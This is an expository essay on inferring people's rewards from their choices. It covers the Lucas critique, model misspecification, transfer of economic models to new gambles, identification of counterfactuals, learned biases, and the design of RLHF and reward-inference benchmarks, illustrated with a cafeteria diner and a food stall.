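Economists have worried about this since the 1940s. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Trygve Haavelmo imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road and finding an exact relationship between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. A driver could use it to hold any speed on that road. But it might fail if something in the engine changed, and it doesn't explain how a car works. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change.

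Jacob Marschak asked in 1953 which decisions require this deeper knowledge. His example was a monopolist deciding how much to produce while paying a tax on each unit. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the firm can sell $q$ units at a price of $10 - q$, and its only cost is a tax of 2 per unit. Its profit is:

$$q(10 - q) - 2q = 8q - q^2$$

If the tax stays at 2, the firm doesn't need to know anything about demand to choose its output. It can try different outputs, fit a curve to the profits, and find that 4 units is best. If the tax rises to 4, the profit becomes $6q - q^2$ and the best output falls to 3, so the old curve no longer shows the best output.

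A firm that had paid many different tax rates could still predict its profit from a fitted curve, using the tax rate as another input. A firm that had only ever paid a rate of 2 needs some theory of how the tax affects its profit, but not a complete one. It can subtract the extra tax, $2q$, from the old curve without working out how much of the 8 comes from demand and how much from the old tax. James Heckman later used the name "Marschak's maxim" for the advice to estimate only the combination of quantities that a decision requires.

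Robert Lucas added in 1976 that people respond to the policies they expect. Governments were using equations that summarised how households and firms had behaved under past policies. If people plan ahead, a new policy changes their plans, and the old equations no longer predict their behaviour. For example, a family will probably save more of a tax cut that it expects to last one year than of a permanent one. An equation fitted to permanent changes in income will overestimate how much the family spends after a temporary cut. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

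### A cafeteria changes its rule

The cafeteria gives a small example of the Lucas critique. The earlier diner who knows that the kitchen puts its fresher dish on the tray takes salad at 73% of lunches when salad is on the tray and at 38% when pasta is. Suppose each dish is the fresher one half the time.

The manager wants people to eat more salad. In the records, salad is almost twice as popular when it is on the tray, so the manager tells the kitchen to put it there every day. A predictor fitted to these old records will forecast a salad share of 73%, and it could score perfectly on held-out lunches from before the change.

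The forecast may hold for a few days. But once the diner learns about the new rule, the tray no longer indicates which dish is fresher. Salad's reward was 1 higher than pasta's when salad was fresher and 0.5 lower when pasta was, so the difference now averages 0.25. With that difference, the Boltzmann formula gives a salad share of 56%.

Giving the model separate terms for reward and bias doesn't prevent the mistake. The model that treats the tray as a frame also forecasts 73%, because it holds the tray's effect on the diner's choices fixed whatever the kitchen does. The invariant quantity in this example is how much the diner values freshness, and a learner can find it only by inferring that the diner used the tray as a sign of freshness.

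### Hidden variables in a wrong model

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes a more general argument about models that predict well for the wrong reasons. He begins with a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$. With plenty of data between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, the best line has a slope of 1, but with data between 1 and 2 the best slope is 3. The first line predicts about 2.8 at $x = 3$, where the correct answer is 9. More data from the same range would not change the line, so this isn't overfitting, which happens when a model has too little data for its complexity.

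Unlike a curve, which has no single true slope, a person may have a true reward even if the learner's model is wrong. Steinhardt warns against assuming that the variable labeled "reward" in the model is a reasonable estimate of it, since fitting gives a hidden variable whatever values help predict the observed data. His example is people who want cold drinks on warm days, in a dataset that doesn't include the temperature. The fitted model may attribute their choices to something else that tends to vary with the weather, or it may underestimate how much people care about which drink they get.

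The diner in an earlier example took salad on 90% of warm days and 56% of cold ones. Suppose a learner doesn't know the weather but knows whether the terrace is open, and the cafeteria opens it only on warm days. The learner predicts the diner's choices as well as if it knew the weather, but it also infers that an open terrace adds about 2 to the reward of salad. If the manager opens the terrace on cold January days to sell more salad, the learner predicts that the diner will take salad 90% of the time, but the diner still takes it only 56% of the time.

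Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many situations, including ones that an intervention would create. The model would then have to be right about every aspect of the reward that would affect a choice in at least one of those situations. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because we don't usually observe what people would have done in situations that didn't occur.

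### What an observer can get wrong about a person

Steinhardt and Evans applied this argument to inferred values. If a learner wrongly thinks a person had some option, it may infer that the person was determined to avoid that option. The learner may also need a theory of the person's mind just to recognise what the person did. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, a learner that labels this as a deliberate action will treat it as evidence of the pilot's values.

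Learners can also be wrong about what people know. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to like walking. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want its side effects. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may seem to want to reset it every week. These errors do little harm to predictions while people's information stays the same. But if the café started closing later, a learner that had inferred that the person likes walking might recommend a longer route.

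Long-term plans cause further trouble because records of them are often incomplete. A website may record a student reading course notes most evenings, but not the exam they pass or the job they get afterwards. Even a complete record may favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99% of their days. A model that includes the goal could get every day right, but a few small errors about the details of the plan would make it less accurate than the first.

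The log score penalises the wrong model more heavily for getting the last day wrong, but doesn't always reverse the ranking. If that model gives boredom a probability of 99% every day, its average negative log-likelihood is 0.056. A model that has the right goal still scores worse if it typically gives the person's actions a probability below about 94.5%. But if a shortcut to the goal appeared, only the model with the right goal would predict that the person would take it.

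Richer data may contain evidence of the goal, since a person who is working towards something does the boring task differently from someone who enjoys it. The best predictor could still miss that evidence, and Steinhardt and Evans give a parallel from language. Linguists think sentences have a branching structure, but for years the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a simple sequence. Knowing the structure helped mainly in rare sentences, which hardly affected the average score.

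### Moving a model to new gambles

Many economists prefer structured models because they expect these models to work better in new settings. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) argues that a model that predicts imperfectly across many settings can be more valuable than one that is highly accurate in a single setting. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether economic models transfer better than black boxes, using data about gambles.

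The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers. Participants had stated the sure sum they considered as good as a gamble with two possible outcomes. The researchers compared expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with two general-purpose methods. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees that sort gambles by yes-or-no questions. The other was kernel regression, which predicts mainly from the sums stated for similar gambles.

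When the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same group, the black boxes were more accurate than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small, perhaps because, as Liang reports, the economic theories capture almost everything that a flexible method can predict from the payoffs and probabilities in gambles of this kind.

The researchers then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. To account for some groups being harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any model achieved when fitted to the target group. A score of 1 means that the transferred model predicted the target group as well as the best model fitted to it, and a score of 2 means that its error was twice as large.

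| Model | Average error within a group (random forest = 1) | Score in a new group, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Kernel regression | About 1 | 1.02 to 5.33 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

Expected utility predicted worst within a group, but its bad transfers were the least severe on this measure. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of transfers, though rarely by much, and its worst error was more than 30 times that of prospect theory. The ranges for prospect theory and the random forest are the same in the 2023 draft and the March 2025 version, which renames the measure "transfer shortfall". If new groups resemble the old ones, each range in the 2025 version has at least an 86% chance of covering the score for a new transfer, up from 81% in the draft.

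The black boxes seem to have done worse because the gambles changed, rather than because they had learned the quirks of particular groups. Andrews and colleagues tested the models on 30 groups from different countries that had valued almost exactly the same gambles. The difference between the black boxes and the economic models nearly disappeared, although any quirks should have caused just as much trouble there. The researchers then pooled the countries, fitted each model to answers about one gamble, and tested it on another. The economic models won by more than in the main comparison, and they stayed ahead when the researchers used three or five gambles for fitting.

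In an example from the paper, one group values an even chance of \$10 or nothing at \$3. We can fit an expected utility curve to this answer, or a decision tree that simply predicts \$3. If another group values the same gamble at \$4, both models are wrong by \$1. But suppose the next gamble pays \$20 with a probability of 10% and \$10 otherwise, and people value it at \$11. The expected utility curve predicts just under \$11, while the tree still predicts \$3.

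The black boxes did particularly badly when all the gambles used for fitting had the same two payoffs. In those cases, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for other transfers. Fitting the models to three groups at a time narrowed the gap. So the problem was partly a lack of variety in the data, which more answers about the same gambles wouldn't fix.

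These results support using structure to predict choices in new situations, but they don't show that the structure is a person's reward, since a bias can stay the same across situations just as a taste can.

Testing a model on a new group of participants also differs from testing it on an intervention. In their 2023 draft, Andrews and colleagues say that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to meet their assumption that the settings are interchangeable. Their method could still apply if researchers had many before-and-after pairs. They cite one study closer to policy, by Michael Gechter and others, in which structural models gave better recommendations than black-box models about cash transfers in new places.

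### When the wrong reward still gives the right prediction

A learner doesn't always need the true reward to predict how a change will affect someone's choices. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021), Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues worked out when all the rewards that fit a person's past behaviour also predict the same behaviour after an intervention. They applied their results to, among other things, a firm's decision to enter or leave a market.

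Take the owner of a food stall who decides each year whether to be open and has a discount factor of 0.9. These two accounts of the owner's rewards predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Decision | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Open the stall | −10 | −5.5 |
| Keep it open for another year | 2 | 1.5 |
| Close it | 0 | −5 |

Under Account B, opening the stall costs 4.5 less, but each further year costs 0.5 more and closing costs 5 more. After discounting, these differences cancel out however long the stall stays open.

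Suppose the town pays owners a subsidy worth 2 when they open a stall. This adds 2 to the first row of both accounts, and the other differences still cancel out, so both predict the same number of new stalls and the town can use either. If the town instead halves the cost of opening, owners save 5 under account A but only 2.75 under account B, so the predictions differ.

The predictions of accounts A and B also differ if the town starts shutting one stall in ten each year at no charge. Under account B, owners whose stalls the town shuts avoid the closing cost of 5, so opening is more attractive than under account A. In general, a learner can safely predict the effect of adding a known amount to a reward, but usually needs further assumptions to predict the effect of changing one of the rewards by a percentage or changing where actions lead.

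The diner with salad on the tray is a simpler case. The record fixes only the sum of the reward difference and the default effect, at about 1. Suppose the cafeteria either gives a discount on pasta that is worth 0.5 to the diner, or makes pasta the default with the same pull that salad had:

| Reward difference | Default effect | Salad share after the discount | Salad share with pasta as the default |
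|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 62% | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 62% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 62% | 27% |
| −1 | 2 | 62% | 5% |

Every row gives the same prediction for the discount, so a manager who only wants to know how much pasta to cook can ignore the ambiguity. But the rows differ in which dish the diner prefers, so a learner could correctly predict the effect of every possible discount and still recommend the wrong dish.

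### Taxes on cars and a new railway

Governments often consider policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that researchers couldn't use past changes to predict what a large cut would do. In 2022, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, including Rust, used drivers' decisions to buy, keep and sell cars under the existing tax to estimate what they value.

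A tax cut lowers the price of a new car by a known amount, but it also changes the value of used cars, so the researchers simulated the whole market under different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust compare this to crash-testing a policy on a computer before it takes effect.

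The simulation is informative only if the model resembles what it simulates, and researchers can occasionally check its forecasts against real outcomes. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden's team used a logit model of commuters' existing choices to forecast that it would carry about 6% of them. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was about 6%. McFadden later said the team had been lucky to come so close. The forecast was about behaviour, so its success doesn't show that the model had separated what commuters wanted from their habits and mistakes.

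### Learning from several environments

A learner can also reduce the ambiguity by watching someone in more than one environment. Suppose the stall owner also has a stall in a town that shuts one in ten stalls each year. Account B predicts that the owner will be keener to open there than account A predicts, so the learner can tell from the owner's behaviour which account is closer to the truth. Earlier work proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough when the learner has the right planner.

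Collecting demonstrations is expensive, so it helps to know which environments to use. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter in that environment. This suits robotics labs, where changing an object's friction costs much less than a skilled operator's time.

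The paper measures how much an agent loses in its worst environment by pursuing the inferred reward instead of the true one. The upper limit on this loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds of demonstrations. Having more environments to choose from doesn't slow this decline. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. In environments outside the available set, though, some error may remain however many demonstrations are given.

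This is the most direct support for premise 4 so far, because it concerns how well rewards guide action in new situations. But the proof assumes that the demonstrator plans optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the demonstrator plans less well than the learner assumes, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. Watching the diner in many cafeterias would be much less useful to a learner with no information about how defaults affect people.

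### Structured models fail too

Structure may not be as reliable in other changed situations as in the Danish and railway examples. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, Rust (2014) agrees that researchers who avoid theory limit themselves unnecessarily, but he also sees "serious limits" to research that uses it. One is that there may be no truly structural models, because a quantity that economists treat as a fixed taste, such as impatience, may change when people's circumstances do.

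Structured models can also predict poorly without any intervention. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* observes that these models often fit data and forecast badly, while flexible models tend to do badly on data unlike what they were trained on. It proposes training a neural network on artificial data from an economic model, then adjusting the network using real data. This network was substantially better at pricing financial options than both the economic model and a network trained only on real data. The economic model gave the network a useful starting point even though it was probably wrong in places.

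A defender of black boxes could even argue that enough variety in the training data would make the economic model unnecessary. A predictor trained on cafeterias with many different rules, and on which rules the diners knew, could learn that people choose the food on the tray only when its placement there indicates freshness. It would then correctly predict what diners do in a new cafeteria that always puts salad on the tray. Marschak's firm is in the same position once it has paid many different tax rates.

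Recent evidence gives this argument some support. Centaur predicted choices well even in experiments outside its varied training data. Mitra, however, was pretrained on many different tables and still predicted that higher fares would often fail to deter travellers. Variety in the training data seems to help most when it includes the kind of change that the learner will later make. But a learner that invents new products or policies will keep creating situations that nobody has recorded.

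Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would continue to smoke even if there were an anti-smoking treatment that worked for everyone. Perhaps he is in denial about the risks, or thinks he would inevitably start again. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, so even unlimited data from randomly varied situations wouldn't lead a standard learner to abandon it. Steinhardt and Evans would still expect an AI system not to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments if it was helping him.

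## Evidence that can separate reward from bias

A learner that uses an accurate model of people needs evidence other than more records of behaviour to recover the values of someone like Bob. Researchers have looked for this evidence in tasks where they already know the reward, in deliberate tests, and in decisions that reveal more about values than most do.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network as a planner that predicts a person's moves from a map and a reward. To infer an unknown reward, they held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted moves matched the real ones.

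Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues tried two ways of adding information. In the first, the learner is given the rewards for some tasks. It uses them to learn how the person turns rewards into moves, then infers the rewards for the other tasks. In the second, the learner is given no rewards, and Shah and colleagues assume instead that people plan fairly well. They train a network to plan using simulated perfect planners, then adjust the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

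The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six basic kinds. One planned perfectly, and two discounted the future hyperbolically, one naively, like Alice, and one with foresight, like Beth. Of the other three, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for twelve in total. The learner was given 8,000 examples of one kind, and in the first setting it was also given the reward for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly for the inferred reward and measured how much of the available true reward this earned.

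| Learner | People without noise | People with noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network, learns planner from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. In the second setting, the same method needed the near-optimal start and recovered only 2.6% of the reward without it.

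The bottom row shows why Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, it recovered 98.1% of the reward from perfect planners, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the loss from planning with an imprecise network. That conclusion fits the results for people without noise, including most of the biased ones. But the exact planner did badly on people with noise, and overall it did worse than both networks that learned the planner.

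### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* does not use a planner. It trains a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to output a reward for new behaviour. The network learns the inference directly, like the classifiers that Grossman and Domingos chose by the probability of the correct class. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of person, and for each kind it did at least as well as the planner learned from known rewards.

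The method also worked on simulated robot arms. In one test, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. Robots that imitated the demonstrator achieved nothing. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means that the object is at its goal, and one trained on the true reward scored 0.90. In another test, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the real goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true reward. A large error did little harm if it was consistent, because the network could learn to correct for it.

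The paper proves that, with enough data, this approach makes the best inferences the behaviour allows, provided that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. That condition is demanding. For example, a network trained on diners who keep the default out of habit would misread diners who keep it because they trust the kitchen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning how people act suboptimally also assumes that their behaviour stays fixed over time, which isn't true of someone still learning a task.

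The examples are also hard to get. The robot experiments normally used 1,280 tasks. With only 80, the score on the harder task fell from 0.78 to 0.50. A simulator supplied all the true rewards. Researchers can pay volunteers for points in a game, but they can't find thousands of people whose feelings about privacy or health they already know.

Even when researchers know the reward, some biases are hard to detect. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who paid attention to only some of the objects on a road. The penalty was 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. From 125 drives by each driver, the researchers could estimate a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. In their model, drivers pay more attention to whatever matters most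 for the plan, and this usually outweighs a tendency to overlook parked cars. A potentially dangerous bias may therefore have little visible effect on ordinary driving.

### A test made of forced failures

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an intervention much harsher than the cafeteria manager's swap of the default can reveal one kind of bias that might otherwise stay hidden.

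Suppose each cafeteria lunch is either good or bad, and a diner learns from experience how often each dish is good. Before each lunch, the diner draws one plausible rate for each dish from their current beliefs and picks the dish with the highest draw. An observer sees only which dishes the diner picks.

The diner may have a static bias, which distorts every experience in the same way. They register a good lunch as good with probability $u$ and a bad lunch as good with probability $v$. If a dish is really good with probability $\mu$, the diner experiences it as good with probability

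$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose salad is good half the time and pasta 60% of the time, and the diner remembers every good lunch correctly but remembers 40% of bad ones as good. Salad then seems good 70% of the time and pasta 76%. Now suppose an unbiased diner with the same initial beliefs eats at a better cafeteria, where those are the true rates. This diner is exactly as likely as the first to make any given sequence of choices.

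The proof goes one lunch at a time. If the two diners remember the same experiences, they have the same beliefs and the same chance of picking each dish. They also have the same chance of remembering the next lunch as good, so their memories continue to match in distribution. So no method that uses only their choices can tell them apart better than guessing, however long the record. But in simulations, an observer who also saw how good the outcomes really were could tell the diners apart.

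The result is different for confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe. Let $m$ be the diner's estimate of how often salad is good. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the diner registers every good lunch correctly but registers a bad one as bad with probability at most $C(1-m)^p$, where $C$ and $p$ describe the bias and $p$ is above 1. The more the diner trusts the salad, the fewer bad salads they notice, so they can keep choosing it forever even if it is the worse dish.

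To test for this, the observer makes the diner take salad several times in a row and makes sure it is bad every time. An unbiased diner loses faith in the salad, while a diner with a strong enough confirmation bias remembers good lunches and becomes even more confident in it.

The theorem describes the diner's beliefs at the start by two numbers, $A$ and $B$, which work like counts of good and bad salads. It applies if

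$$C B^p \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{(A+B+\ell)^p} \le \frac{\delta}{6}$$

The left side is an upper limit on the chance that the biased diner ever notices a forced failure. If the condition holds, then after some finite number of failures, if the diner picks salad again, the observer can call them biased and be wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

In the main simulation, $A$ was 5 and $B$ was 1. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased diner expects salad to be good 23% of the time, while a biased diner who noticed none of the failures expects it to be good 95% of the time. At that point their choices differed by at least 90 percentage points, although the proof guaranteed a gap that large only after 260 failures.

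But the simulated bias was extreme, with $C$ at 0.01 and $p$ at 2, so at first the diner notices only about one bad salad in 3,600. If $C$ is 1, the diner notices one in 36, and the theorem applies only to someone whose beliefs are equivalent to having seen about 60 good salads and one bad one. Still, the simulated test often worked for biases weaker than the theorem covers.

### Where the test fails and what it costs

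Forced failures can't expose a static bias if the person never mistakes a failure for a success. For example, a diner who overlooks some good lunches but notices every bad one chooses like an unbiased diner at a correspondingly worse cafeteria. Forced failures don't change this, because both diners register each one as a failure. If the biased diner sometimes remembers bad lunches as good, forced failures affect the two differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out how many forced failures an observer would need to tell them apart. They also leave open whether someone could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

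The test also provides little evidence about values. Everyone in the model wants good lunches, and the observer tries to find out whether they learn accurately from experience. A diner who keeps ordering salad for their health would therefore look biased.

The test imposes 16 bad lunches in a row, which Biechy and colleagues think would be enough to frustrate people or drive them away. A gentler version lets the diner choose freely and spoils the salad only when they pick it. This version took 27 rounds to separate the two kinds of diner, but it reduced the average number of failures for an unbiased diner from 16.1 to 9.6. The researchers want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and would limit tests to low-stakes settings where people have agreed to take part and can check the evidence.

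Getting consent could make a reasonable person look biased, because someone who knows that the failures may be staged has a good reason to ignore them. Even without a warning, a diner who has had years of good salads may be right to think that two weeks of bad ones are a fluke.

### Decisions that reveal more

Some naturally occurring situations reveal people's priorities. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an official who decides whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfect test shows that the traveller is healthy, any official will let them go, so we can't infer from the decision how this official weighs public health against freedom. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, officials with different priorities will decide differently.

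Let $q$ be the probability that the traveller is ill. Quarantining a healthy person has a loss of $c$, and releasing an ill one has a loss of $1-c$. The expected loss is $c(1-q)$ for quarantine and $(1-c)q$ for release, so quarantine is the better choice when $q$ is above $c$. A learner can therefore find $c$ from the probability at which the official switches from release to quarantine. If the values of $q$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the official always knows whether the traveller is ill, no number of decisions is enough to estimate $c$ that precisely.

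The method also works for some kinds of bad decisions. Suppose a doctor in a hectic emergency room decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack using only their blood pressure and heart rate. A learner that knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone and look for the probability at which the doctor's decision switches. It needs no more decisions than the formula for a perfect doctor gives. If the learner doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, it can still recover $c$ under an extra technical condition, but halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

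This is a rare case where a learner can recover an exact preference from someone who chooses badly in an unknown way. However, the result requires the doctor to make the best use of the measurements they do consider, and Laidlaw and Russell leave prospect theory to future work. Suppose the doctor treats any patient with at least a 10% risk, but only because a 10% risk feels to them like 18.6%, as prospect theory's 1992 probability weights imply for a gain. The learner would infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 9 times as bad as a needless treatment, when the doctor really considers it 4.4 times as bad. The decisions fit a single threshold perfectly, so the learner could not detect the error from them.

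### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to make people behave more like the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used the delivery game, where people may judge a stretch of driving by its total reward or by its regret. The researchers taught everyone the payoffs, then tried to change only how people used those payoffs to compare two stretches of driving.

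Showing people each drive's total reward or regret made their answers fit the corresponding model better and improved the rewards inferred from those answers. But nobody could do this in practice without already knowing the reward, so the researchers also tried teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities, and rewording the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements by total reward, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgements by regret.

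| Method | Model people were meant to follow | Did answers fit it better? | Were the inferred rewards better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Total reward | Yes | No, worse |
| Teaching | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a different game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

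Each group had only 9 or 10 people, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs. Still, better fit to a model and better inferred rewards didn't always occur together. People taught to use total reward followed that model closely, but the learner inferred worse rewards from their answers. The researchers attribute this to problems with identifiability, which had also affected the total-reward model in the earlier delivery experiment. In a second game, people taught to use regret didn't follow that model any better, perhaps because the training had tired them, yet the learner inferred better rewards from their answers than from those of untrained people.

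The paper also suggests asking both kinds of question. People's answers about outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and their answers about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Together, the answers would give a learner more information than either kind would alone.

All of this depends on the training changing how people express their values, not the values themselves. The researchers could check their results against payoffs they had taught people. A company that trained annotators to judge chatbots by a certain rule would have no such check, and might learn the rule instead of what the annotators want.

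### Asking people what they think

A learner could also ask people how satisfied they were with an outcome, or which of their choices they endorse after thinking about them. Such survey answers helped show that Facebook's ranking algorithm was learning from careless clicks. But answering a question is also behaviour, so the learner needs an observation model for the answers too.

The delivery-game researchers argue that human judgements are more like survey measurements than direct observations of stable preferences. They cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they think their answers will train an AI system. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge an option differently when they read a description of it than when they experience it. Abels and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. They gave their personas 15 standard tests of social and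 environmental preferences, and the preferences estimated from these tests didn't consistently predict how the personas played the games. Models fitted to one game had some success in predicting the others.

Ratings can still help if we can limit their errors. The diner's original lunches show only that the reward difference $d$ and the default effect $b$ add up to about 1. Suppose the diner also rates salad 0.8 higher than pasta, on the same scale as the rewards, but may exaggerate by some amount $s$ to seem healthy:

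$$d + b = 1 \qquad\qquad d + s = 0.8$$

There are still more unknowns than equations. But if the manager is confident that $s$ is between 0 and 0.5, the manager can infer that $d$ is between 0.3 and 0.8, so the diner prefers salad however strong the default effect is. This inference relies on an assumption about exaggeration instead of one about habit, which is an improvement only if the assumption about exaggeration is easier to defend.

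Another option is to give some annotators' judgments more weight than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies $\beta$ with each judgment, whereas earlier methods used one value for everyone or adjusted it to the difficulty of the question. Discounting every judgment on a tricky question would also discount those of annotators who weren't misled. But a lower $\beta$ only makes the learner treat a judgment as noisier. If annotators keep rewarding confident wrong answers, the learner will give those comparisons less weight, but it needs other evidence to learn that the confident answers were worse.

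### What a benchmark would need

Existing choice benchmarks can't be used to compare these methods, because they don't record what people value. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues show what such benchmarks can miss. They moved the walls in their grids, kept the rewards the same, and counted how many of a perfect planner's moves each learner could predict.

| Learner | Moves predicted | Reward recovered |
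|---|---|---|
| Network, learns planner and rewards together with no near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The first learner predicted the most moves correctly for all twelve kinds of simulated person, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Counting correct predictions is a crude measure because several moves are often equally good, and the log score might have ranked the learners differently. Still, anyone who chose a learner by this count would have chosen one of the two worst at recovering rewards.

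A benchmark for inference would therefore need cases where researchers know the reward independently of the choices. Simulated people are the easiest to obtain, but they have only the biases that someone thought to program. Volunteers paid for points are more realistic, but researchers would have to check that the volunteers cared about the points and report how many people they excluded.

The benchmark would also need more than one score. In Shah and colleagues' grids, a learner that finds the best square can send someone there and get nearly the maximum score, even if it is wrong about every other square. The benchmark should therefore measure how much probability the learner assigns to the true reward, and how well the inferred reward works after the walls, the defaults or the consequences of actions change.

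The test cases should include biases that were absent from the training data. *Supervised Reward Inference* came close to the maximum score on the grids after training on the same kind of person it was tested on, so its score doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar bias.

Some of the benchmark's cases should be impossible to solve from choices alone, such as two diners with opposite tastes who order identical lunches. A good learner would split its probability between the two rewards, and the log score would penalise it for guessing confidently. The benchmark could offer a second default, a record of outcomes, or a set of ratings, and measure how much each one helps. It should also measure the burden each puts on the people involved, so that a method needing 16 forced failures doesn't beat one needing a single question just by being slightly more accurate.

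Researchers can decide what a point is worth in a game, but not how much a volunteer values their friends or their work. A learner could infer every assigned reward well and still be wrong about those values, and the benchmark would have no true answer to check it against.
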